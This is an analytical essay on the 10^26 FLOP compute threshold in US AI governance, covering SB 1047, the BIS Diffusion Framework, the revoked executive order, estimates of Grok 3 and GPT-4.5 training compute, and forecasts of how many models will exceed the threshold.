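Fine-tuning is another reason to doubt that compute measures danger well, because a small amount can change how a model behaves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited leaked specifications, which it treated as only roughly reliable, that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee converted to about 200,000 tokens. That is about one token for every 65 million in GPT-4's training data, yet the bill transferred responsibility from the original developer only when fine-tuning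 used almost a third as much compute as the threshold for an original model. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee its model's safety against all the fine-tuning below that level.

The coalition also predicted that the threshold would be obsolete within a year. In a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds, the researcher Sara Hooker similarly warned that they could quickly become outdated, and she questioned compute as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler thought that some of her points were relevant, but that she had misjudged what thresholds are for and misdescribed the regulations that already used them. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Hooker's objection is very damaging if a threshold is supposed to measure risk, but a threshold used as a filter can tolerate a fair amount of error, provided that someone adjusts it from time to time.

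On either view, more efficient algorithms erode a fixed compute threshold. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimated that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP would require only 10^25 about two and a half years later. Heim and Koessler replied that this erosion is gradual, which gives regulators time to react. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a few large developers tend to reach the most advanced capabilities first. If they test their models properly, everyone else has some time to prepare defences before smaller developers catch up.

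That second reply is fairly convincing for a general model, where the largest run usually comes first. It is less convincing if a smaller developer finds a better method before the large ones do, or if two and a half years is too short to build a defence against a threat such as a new biological weapon. The bill's original performance test would have accounted for efficiency gains directly, but nobody knew how to apply its definition.

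Critics also called the number arbitrary. Heim and Koessler conceded that the risk from models at different levels of compute was highly uncertain. One reason is that abilities can seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Some researchers argue that these jumps are an illusion caused by all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* answers that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Even if improvement is smooth, nobody in 2024 could calculate how many operations it would take to train a model that could help someone build a weapon.

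An arbitrary number can still be useful if the alternatives are worse. Heim and Koessler thought capability tests and risk estimates were too slow for a first filter. They also considered "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms, and judged it closer to the actual risk but much harder to measure. They argued that a compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer that cuts its training compute to stay below it will generally have a less capable model. This is true for a given training method, but a company that finds a better method can use less compute without losing capability.

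Another worry was that cheaper chips would bring start-ups under the rules. Heim and Koessler gave this as a reason to raise a threshold over time. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener said most smaller start-ups would be exempt because the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. This is a good answer for companies training their own models. A start-up that could train a 10^26 FLOP model for $20 million would have been exempt, but this also means the bill would not have covered the model, whatever it could do.

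### Above, at or below the frontier

Part of the dispute was about where to put the threshold. A threshold set above the frontier covers no existing model and gives the government notice of the next generation. One at the frontier covers the newest models, which regulators can examine. One below the frontier, as the European threshold was, also covers more companies and models that have been in use for some time.

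Heim and Koessler write that a low threshold may include harmless models, while a high one may leave out dangerous ones. Nobody knew how dangerous models of each size were, so nobody could confidently minimise both errors. SB 1047's sponsors accepted the risk of leaving out dangerous models. The bill would not have applied to GPT-4 even if it had turned out to be able to cause a critical harm, which the Assembly committee considered possible but unlikely.

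The Assembly committee expected training runs to outgrow the bill's fixed threshold. It wrote that in five years, rigorously testing models trained with 10^26 operations might make no sense if models trained with 10^27 to 10^29 existed. It also thought that models trained with 10^25 operations might one day become dangerous as data and designs improved. The threshold might therefore need to be raised or lowered, depending on which happened first.

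Heim and Koessler likewise concluded that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while evidence that the models above it are harmless is a reason to raise it. They added considerations unrelated to the models, such as how many people want to misuse AI and how well hospitals, governments and other institutions could cope with an attack. A regulator who knew exactly how much compute every developer used might therefore still not know whether to raise or lower the threshold.

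### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that the state might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. His main objection was that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

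The factual claim about small models was sound, as the bill's defenders mostly admitted. Newsom's view of what should follow from it is less clear.

A lower compute threshold would have had almost no effect by itself, because the $100 million condition would have remained. At Clark's price, the bill would have applied from 1.44 × 10^26 operations whether the law specified 10^26 or 10^25. To reach smaller models, the legislature would have had to cut the dollar amount as well. A 10^25 run cost about $7 million at that price, and the specialised models that worried Newsom might use far less compute. A general threshold of 10^23 would have covered runs costing about $70,000, including those of university laboratories and many start-ups. Newsom feared that the bill would curtail innovation, so he is unlikely to have preferred this.

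Raising the threshold would have exempted some large systems from the strict standards he objected to, but it would also have left more models uncovered, widening the gap he described.

The remaining option is to have no compute threshold, which seems closest to what Newsom wanted. He described the central question as whether to regulate by cost and computation or to evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of these factors. But someone would still have to decide which systems to evaluate. Evaluating all of them would impose costs on small developers that SB 1047 spared them. If the state evaluated only some, it would need a way to choose them before it had any test results, as SB 1047 did by using compute.

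Newsom's remarks about high-risk settings suggest regulating uses of AI instead of models. This works well for hiring or medical decisions, where a known organisation uses the system for a known purpose. It is less suited to the harms SB 1047 addressed, since someone using a model to design a weapon will not register that use with the state. The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that restrictions on use are of little value if a developer has already released an unsafe system and nobody can enforce them on its users.

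A more direct answer to Newsom's objection would have been to keep the general threshold and add a much lower one for models in particularly dangerous fields, as the executive order had done for biology. Heim and Koessler also suggested combining compute with capability tests or with the number of people using a model. The state could have made any of these additions and kept its rules for the largest models. If a law misses some dangerous models, that is a reason to extend it or pass another. It is an argument against the law only if people would wrongly believe they were fully protected, and Newsom offered no evidence that they would. He had signed more than a dozen bills on other AI risks in the previous 30 days, so SB 1047 would not have been the public's only protection.

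Newsom's demand for evidence was harder to answer. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and the bill's supporters could not point to data showing that models became dangerous around 10^26 FLOP. No such data could exist until someone trained and tested models of that size. The bill would have required developers to run those tests and keep the results, which would have supplied some of the missing evidence, but only after the state had adopted the threshold.

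When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also announced that several academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, would lead an analysis of the risks and capabilities of leading models, West Hawaii Today reported. California used the 10^26 threshold again a year later, in SB 53.

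## January to May 2025: the order is revoked and the first known model passes 10^26

The federal government used the 10^26 threshold again in January 2025, in a rule on exporting AI models that the Commerce Department issued a week before President Biden left office. By mid-May the government had abandoned both this rule and the 2023 executive order. In the meantime, Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 3, the first model that public estimates place clearly above 10^26 FLOP.

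| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| early January | Musk announces that xAI has finished pre-training Grok 3 |
| 13 January | BIS issues the export rule, known as the AI Diffusion Framework |
| 20 January | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 17 February | xAI launches Grok 3 |
| 27 February | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 |
| 13 May | the Commerce Department announces that it is rescinding the Framework |
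| 15 May | date on which companies would have had to start complying with the Framework |

xAI therefore finished the main stage of Grok 3's training while the executive order was still in force, and launched the model four weeks after Trump revoked it.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

Most of the Framework dealt with exports of AI chips, but it also put some model weights under export control. The Federal Register text creates a new export classification, 4E091, for certain "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) says the control applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold as "more than" 10^26, but the difference would hardly matter in practice because no real training run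 stops at exactly that number.

BIS gave the usual reason for basing the threshold on compute, which it called "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold over time.

A company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. BIS would normally have approved exports to 18 allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and refused exports to all other countries. Under a large exception, companies based in the United States or those 18 allies could have kept weights in secure data centres in most other countries without a licence. BIS also claimed authority over models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would know about this claim, let alone submit to it.

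The Framework came closer to a cap than any other American use of 10^26. Data-centre operators could apply for a general approval to receive chips abroad, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists the conditions. One condition barred them from training a 4E091 model outside the United States and the listed allies without BIS's permission. They could fine-tune such a model elsewhere if this took no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original. SB 1047 used the same percentage for a few weeks in June 2024. These conditions restricted only where a company could train, so it could still train a model of any size in the United States.

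*The Open Weight Paradox* puts the threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time. That is about right for released models, since Gemini Ultra's training compute was estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The comparison leaves out the much larger model that xAI had just finished pre-training.

### How open-weight models could raise the export threshold

The Framework did not control open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It also exempted closed models that were no better than the best open ones. Stopping a company from sending such a model's weights abroad would achieve little, because a rival government could download an equally good open model for free.

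ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this second exemption in terms of compute. The control did not apply to a model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so the threshold could "float upwards" as developers published larger ones:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the training compute of the most advanced open-weight model

In January 2025 the fixed number, 10^26 FLOP, was the larger of the two. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest open-weight model in Epoch AI's list, had used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta was working on a bigger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, but Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for it was 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so publishing it would not have raised the threshold. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, every closed model below that level would have become free to export.

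This made the Framework's threshold partly relative, though it followed the largest open model rather than the largest model overall. The threshold could also only rise, so the formula would not have covered a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP even if better methods had made it dangerous.

Two other law firms instead describe the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open ones, even above 10^26 operations (Gibson Dunn; Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Comparing capability can give a different result from comparing operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published its V3 model in December 2024 after using roughly 2.8 million chip-hours, a small fraction of what a 10^26 run needs. If an American company had spent 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on a closed model that turned out worse than V3, the model's weights would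 have been exempt under a capability comparison but controlled under an operations comparison by BIS.

A developer could classify its own model or ask BIS to do it. ArentFox Schiff suggested asking BIS if the comparison proved difficult. SB 1047's first drafts also made developers compare their models with someone else's, but the Framework used a model that existed and those drafts used a hypothetical one.

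In January 2025, the best closed models were probably ahead of the open ones, and their weights were worth protecting. *The Open Weight Paradox* therefore goes too far in arguing that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic because developers such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek could publish anything they liked. The argument would have become stronger if open-weight developers had caught up.

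### Trump revokes the executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with dozens of Biden's other directives. Three days later he signed a new order on AI, which instructed officials to review everything the government had done under Executive Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

The 10^26 reporting threshold was easy to remove because Section 4.2 was a presidential instruction to the Commerce Department, which the next president could withdraw. BIS had proposed permanent quarterly reporting in September 2024 but had not issued a final rule, so there was no regulation to repeal. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to demand information from companies, but the Commerce Department was no longer under orders to use this power on AI developers.

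The Framework remained in place after the revocation because BIS had issued it under export-control law, mainly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and not under the executive order. At the end of January, Gibson Dunn still expected the new administration to keep much of it and advised companies to prepare.

### How much compute Grok 3 used

xAI launched Grok 3 late on Monday 17 February. It has not published the model's parameter count or the amount of training data, so the first of the two standard methods, counting operations from the design, is unavailable. Outsiders have to work from the hardware and from what the company has said.

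Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3, more than four times the threshold. It rates the estimate as high-precision, which may overstate the strength of the evidence. Epoch AI says it bases its xAI estimates on training time, available hardware and statements by the company and Musk.

xAI's statements about Grok 3's training compute don't quite agree. When Musk announced that pre-training was complete, he wrote that it had taken ten times the compute of Grok 2, the company's previous model. At the launch, xAI's researchers said 10 to 15 times, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). Two days later, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) claimed ten times the compute of "previous state-of-the-art models", without naming any.

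Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten to fifteen times this is 3.0 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26, so Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 is at the top of the range that xAI gave. The multiple may not refer to training compute, however. R&D World reports the same numbers, ten and perhaps fifteen, as a comparison between xAI's new computer and its old one, and a computer ten times as fast does ten times as much work only if it runs for the same amount of time.

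The hardware gives a separate check. xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, a cluster in Memphis that it launched in September 2024 with 100,000 H100 chips. R&D World gives the total as about 200 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), although it cites only Wikipedia. With 100,000 chips, that is 2,000 hours or 83 days, which fits between September and early January. At the H100's peak speed in the 16-bit format and 40% utilisation, the total is:

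200 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The table shows how far the answer moves with other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Training compute of Grok 3 |
|---|---|
| 10 times Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 15 times Grok 2 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| 200 million GPU-hours, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| 200 million GPU-hours, 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 200 million GPU-hours, 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 5.7 × 10^26 |
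| 100,000 chips for 60 days, 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 1.5 × 10^26 |

The true figure may well be closer to 3 × 10^26 than to Epoch AI's 4.6 × 10^26. Even if xAI had used Colossus only for this training run from the start of September to early January, the cluster would have performed only a little over 4 × 10^26 16-bit operations at 40% utilisation. To reach 4.6 × 10^26, xAI would have had to use 8-bit numbers for part of the work, run the chips more efficiently than usual, or do substantial training after Musk's announcement, all of which are possible.

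### Could Grok 3 have been below the threshold?

Epoch AI's estimate would have to be far too high for xAI's training run to have used less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three in its best-supported figures, and a third of this estimate is still 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. For 200 million GPU-hours at 16-bit precision, the total would be under 10^26 only if utilisation were below 14%, and Epoch AI's typical range is 30–50%. At 40% utilisation over 83 days, xAI would have had to use fewer than about 35,000 of Colossus's 100,000 chips, which would be hard to explain given its hurry to build the cluster.

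The comparison with Grok 2 is weaker evidence. If Grok 2 used only a third of the compute Epoch AI estimates, and Grok 3 used ten times as much as Grok 2, Grok 3 would be almost exactly at the threshold. But the hardware calculation does not depend on Grok 2, so both estimates would have to be badly wrong for Grok 3 to be below the threshold.

The evidence doesn't rule out that xAI exaggerated. The chip count and the multiples come from the company or its owner, who both had reason to make the model sound big, and nobody outside the company has audited the run. If Musk's "10X" had really been three times, and the run had used only a fraction of the cluster, Grok 3 would have used about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Nothing on the public record suggests that this happened.

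Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (30 May 2025) named Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The dataset contains only models that developers have announced, which they may do months after training. Grok 3 is therefore only the first known model above the threshold, since another company could have done a larger run earlier without announcing it.

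### The run passed 10^26 before Trump revoked the order

At 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, Colossus would have performed 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If pre-training took 83 days and ended in the first days of January, it began in mid-October and passed 10^26 around the second week of November 2024. In the slowest case in the table, with 60 days of training at 30% utilisation, it would have passed 10^26 in mid-December.

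Both dates are rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on either. Musk's claim was about pre-training alone, and Shilov also concluded from the timing, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, that xAI had done this stage on Colossus. If pre-training used more than 10^26 FLOP, as almost every plausible calculation suggests, it had passed that threshold by early January at the latest, about two weeks before the executive order was revoked.

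When Trump revoked the order, no developer had released a model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, but this does not prove that the order's threshold was never triggered.

The claim is therefore probably correct about released models. But the order also covered models still in development and training runs that a company had only planned. xAI would have been covered from some point in 2024, when it decided to train a model of this size on Colossus, as would any other developer with firm plans for a 10^26 run. The order was meant to inform the government about such models before their release, so the absence of a released one is almost no evidence of whether the threshold was working.

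The cluster condition may also have applied to xAI. At launch, Colossus had 100,000 H100s, which put it about 1% below the order's speed threshold in 16-bit and well above it in 8-bit. The order did not specify which format to use, so it was unclear whether Colossus qualified. xAI was already planning to expand it to 200,000 chips, which would have put it over the threshold in either format.

### What the government was told is still secret

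The public record does not show whether xAI reported Grok 3. The Commerce Department did not publish the list of companies that received its January 2024 survey, and xAI may not have been on it. Even if it was, xAI could have answered truthfully without mentioning Grok 3, because the survey came about eight months before Colossus started up. BIS may have sent follow-up questions later that year, but it has not disclosed any.

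The quarterly system BIS proposed in September 2024 would have dealt with this. A developer planning to start a 10^26 run in mid-October would have had to notify BIS by mid-July, and then answer detailed questions. But BIS proposed the system only about a month before xAI probably began the run, and never put it into effect.

The survey files remained confidential after the revocation because the confidentiality rule is in the Defense Production Act, not the order. The government may well have received several reports of planned runs above the threshold, but it may also have received none.

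### Other early candidates

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out ten days after Grok 3, is the hardest model to place above or below the threshold. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about two-thirds of the threshold, and rates the precision of that estimate as low. The estimate appears to be based on benchmark scores. If it is too low by a factor of 1.6, which is less than that method's average error, GPT-4.5 was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

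The estimate may also be too low because the method assumes that a model performs about as well as others trained with the same amount of compute. It therefore underestimates the compute used to train a disappointing model, and GPT-4.5 was widely considered one. Epoch AI's Josh You believes that OpenAI itself found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But the method also tends to overestimate compute for newer models, and it is hard to say which bias is larger here.

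Epoch AI seems to have had doubts about the number too. Elsewhere in the list, it groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model by compute, which would be odd if Grok 3 had used seven times as much. OpenAI certainly had enough GPUs to pass the threshold. You estimates that it owned about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 30,000 H100s for 100 days. GPT-4.5 may well have passed the threshold, and if so it probably did it before the revocation, because OpenAI released the model so soon afterwards. But the published evidence isn't strong enough to count it as a model that passed 10^26.

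Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but calls the figure speculative. It started from an earlier Anthropic model, guessed how much the company had scaled up, and arrived at a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be on either side of the threshold. There is no estimate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro beyond the judgement that they exceeded 10^25. Google has more than enough chips for a 10^26 run, so one of its models could have passed the threshold before Grok 3.

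The case is much stronger for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and in mid-2026 still listed it as the largest known training run. It also estimates that the training used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, almost five times the cost threshold in SB 1047.

The two Grok 4 figures, 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 246 million chip-hours, are consistent only if the chips ran at 57% utilisation in 16-bit, which is above the usual range, or at about 29% in 8-bit. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Both totals are well above the 10^26 threshold, and Grok 4 would fall below it only if 16-bit utilisation were under about 11%. Transformer reports that some people credit xAI with a run of 10^27 FLOP, but calls the claim dubious and says that other estimates are closer to 10^26.

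Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's training compute by scaling up from what it knew about Grok 3's training, using statements from xAI that it describes as "often vague". If the Grok 3 figure is too high, the Grok 4 figure probably is too, so the second estimate does not independently confirm the first.

### The Framework ends before anyone has to comply

The Framework took effect on 13 January and was published in the Federal Register on 15 January. Companies had 120 days from publication, until 15 May, to comply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it.

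Grok 3 was probably above the Framework's threshold, and xAI had not published its weights, so from 15 May the company would have needed a licence or an exemption to send them abroad. The requirement was dropped two days before that date, so the export threshold never restricted any model.

At first, the rescission was only a decision not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would formalize the rescission with a notice in the Federal Register and write a replacement rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Freshfields adds that BIS promised a less burdensome replacement. The rule's official record, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), links to an entry in the government's regulatory agenda titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". An agenda entry shows only that an agency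 intends to issue a rule.

The guidance that BIS published with the announcement was about chips, including how to prevent their diversion and what could happen to companies that supplied them for training AI models in China. The Commerce Department returned to controlling exports of the models themselves in June 2026, when it sent a letter to one company, Anthropic, citing the Export Control Reform Act (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

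## How long the headroom lasted

In October 2023, the largest known training run, GPT-4's, would have needed nearly five times as much compute to reach 10^26 FLOP. Training compute was growing by about that factor every year, so the threshold had about a year of headroom from GPT-4's release. More than half of that year had passed when President Biden signed the executive order. The first model known to exceed the threshold, Grok 3, came out almost a year later than this estimate suggests.

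### The formula

If the largest run grows by the same factor every year, the time until it reaches a threshold is:

years of headroom = ln(threshold ÷ largest run) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a threshold is 25 times the largest run and compute grows fivefold a year, the headroom is two years, because 5 × 5 = 25. Logarithms give the number of years when the ratio isn't a whole-number power of the annual growth factor.

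Epoch AI has published slightly different growth rates for training compute. An early survey of large models used 4 times a year, and a forecast from May 2025 used 4.6. *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives 5 times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval for this last figure is 4 to 6, so the three rates are compatible.

The growth in the May 2025 forecast has three sources. Each year, spending on the largest cluster roughly triples, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing speed, and the longest runs get about 13% longer. Together, these multiply training compute by about 4.4 a year, close to the forecast's 4.6.

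For GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and 4.6 times a year:

ln(10^26 ÷ 2.1 × 10^25) ÷ ln(4.6) = 1.561 ÷ 1.526 ≈ 1.02 years

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, so the trend reaches 10^26 in late March 2024. The table shows the same calculation for the other growth rates and for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023 and trained with an estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Starting point | 4 times a year | 4.6 times a year | 5 times a year |
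|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13.5 months: late April 2024 | 12.3 months: late March 2024 | 11.6 months: early March 2024 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 6.0 months: early June 2024 | 5.5 months: late May 2024 | 5.2 months: mid-May 2024 |

The estimated crossing date is slightly later if based on Gemini Ultra, which used less compute than the trend from GPT-4 predicted. On either basis, frontier training runs were four to seven months from crossing the threshold when Biden signed the order.

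The choice of growth rate moves the date projected from GPT-4 by less than two months, but an error in the estimate of GPT-4's compute could move it much more. If GPT-4 used three times as much compute as estimated, the trend reached 10^26 FLOP in July 2023, before the order existed. If it used a third as much, the date moves to December 2024.

Under the same formula, a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would have added only ln(10) ÷ ln(4.6), or 1.5 years, of headroom. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP had about minus half a year of headroom measured from GPT-4, because GPT-4 was already above it.

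### Why Grok 3 came later than the trend

xAI launched Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, about 15 and a half months after the order, 23 months after GPT-4's release and a little over 14 months after the announcement of Gemini Ultra. The formula had given about 12 months from GPT-4 and five or six from Gemini Ultra.

Growth in training compute had not slowed by the time Grok 3 launched. If the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 4 a year since GPT-4, it would have reached 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP by then. A factor of 4.6 gives 4.0 × 10^26, and a factor of 5 gives 4.7 × 10^26. Epoch AI's August 2026 table estimates that Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, down from its earlier estimate of 4.6 × 10^26. Both estimates fall within this range.

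Gemini Ultra remained the largest known released model for 14 months, and the next one to exceed it was seven times larger. New clusters help explain such jumps. A company that has just connected 100,000 chips has little reason to stop training at 10^26 FLOP when a few more weeks would give it a much larger model. The size of the largest known run therefore rises in steps, but the formula fits a smooth curve to them. With steps this large, the predicted date can be wrong by a year even when the growth rate is right.

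Companies also spend the compute for a model several months before its public release, as Epoch AI notes. xAI's training run for Grok 3 had probably passed 10^26 in November or December 2024, about 12 to 14 months after the order. The order's reporting duty applied to training and even to plans for it, so the government had two or three months less headroom than the release dates suggest. The lag doesn't explain why Grok 3 missed the trend date, because the formula starts from GPT-4's release, which also came after its training, and a constant lag cancels out.

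The third complication is that companies don't disclose their training compute. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. By August 2026 it had raised the estimate to 3.8 × 10^26, nearly four times the threshold and slightly more than the figure for Grok 3. The new figure only partly settles an earlier doubt about GPT-4.5, because it is also an outside estimate, and its "Likely" label means an error band of a factor of ten. But if it is about right, OpenAI may have passed 10^26 before xAI did.

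The early survey by Epoch AI had projected that the top models would surpass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first model known to have done so was released seven weeks after the year ended, though at least one training run had probably passed the threshold during 2024.

### Two forecasts of how many models would follow

How many models pass a threshold matters more to a regulator than when the first one does. Two groups forecast that number in spring 2025.

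Epoch AI's forecast first estimates the compute of the largest training run in each future year by multiplying spending on the largest cluster, the computing speed a dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then assumes that smaller models will be spread out below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, adjusted for how many developers keep close to the frontier. It also assumes that the total number of models per year will grow by 18% annually, the average rate since 2010. For each year, it draws that many models at random from the distribution and counts those above 10^26 FLOP.

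The median result is about 10 models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. There are also two more extreme scenarios:

- In the conservative one, investment levels off after the clusters already under construction, and only about three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest. This gives about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030.
- In the aggressive one, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030 and more than 50 models a year are near the frontier. This gives about 80 models by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

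The median scenario also assumes a $200 billion cluster in 2030. Epoch AI first assumed $300 billion, but lowered the figure because the electricity needed to train all the predicted models looked unreasonably high.

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning made the other forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, in April 2025. They began with the world's total compute for AI and divided it up. Past data suggested that compute for training grew 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply suggested 3.4-fold growth in compute for all AI work. They gave the lower figure three times the weight:

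0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1 times a year

They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They also assumed that the largest run each year would use between 5% and 50% of the training total, and that models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest would together use about 90%. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different random values.

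| By the end of | Epoch AI: median (scenarios) | Kumar and Manning: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 30 (10–80) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 80 | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | not given | 81 (45–148) |
| 2029 | 235 (61–528) | not given |

The table treats Epoch AI's "by 2028" as the start of that year, in line with its wording for 2027 and 2030. The two forecasts agree quite well for the end of 2026 but differ more after that. Both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The database covers models that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important.

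Both forecasts did well when tested on earlier years. For 2020 to 2023, every observed count at lower thresholds fell within Kumar and Manning's 90% range, but this was a fairly easy test because they had fitted their model to data from 2017 to 2023.

The forecasts count released models, and that number can differ from the number a particular law covers. An American law might not cover a Chinese model that nobody offers in the United States, but it might cover a company that substantially modifies someone else's model. Epoch AI counts a training run and everything built on it as one model, so it counts DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 reasoning model built from it once, but a law could count them separately.

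Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover any new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median estimate stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of about 6 to 35. For the fixed threshold, their year-end medians rise by roughly 17 models in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. The two kinds of threshold would therefore cover similar numbers of new models in 2026, but the fixed one would cover more than twice as many by 2028. A regulator with a fixed budget would prefer the steady number if danger depends on how close a model is to the frontier rather than on how much compute it used.

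### What the 2026 data can say about the forecasts

There is too little public data for 2026 to do a proper check. In Epoch AI's August table, Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, all from 2025, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Claude Opus 4, which had a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 a year earlier, no longer has a figure.

At least a dozen leading closed models released between November 2025 and June 2026 have no figure either. They include GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, five Claude models from Anthropic, two Gemini models from Google and Meta's Muse Spark. If twelve of them each came from a separate run above 10^26 FLOP, the total would be about 15 by mid-2026. That is within Kumar and Manning's range of 12 to 38 for the end of 2026 and well below Epoch AI's median of 30. But several of the twelve may be updated versions of the same underlying model, which Epoch AI would count only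 once, and some may have used less than 10^26.

Counting only the documented cases would make both forecasts look much too high, mostly because developers keep compute figures secret. Epoch AI did not expect missing figures to affect its projections much. Only 44 of the 70 notable models of 2023 had a known figure, but when it extended the trends in both counts to 2030, the yearly totals were fairly close, at 140 and 155. That gap was much smaller than the one between its scenarios. Secrecy among the largest developers has since made that assumption doubtful.

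### GPT-5 and the move away from larger pre-training runs

Both the headroom formula and the forecasts assume that developers will keep training larger models. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably broke that pattern. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold and about a sixth of Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5. The estimate is speculative, with an error band of a factor of 31 in either direction (2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27), so it does not by itself show that GPT-5 was below 10^26. What researchers know about OpenAI's resources gives some support to the comparison with GPT-4.5.

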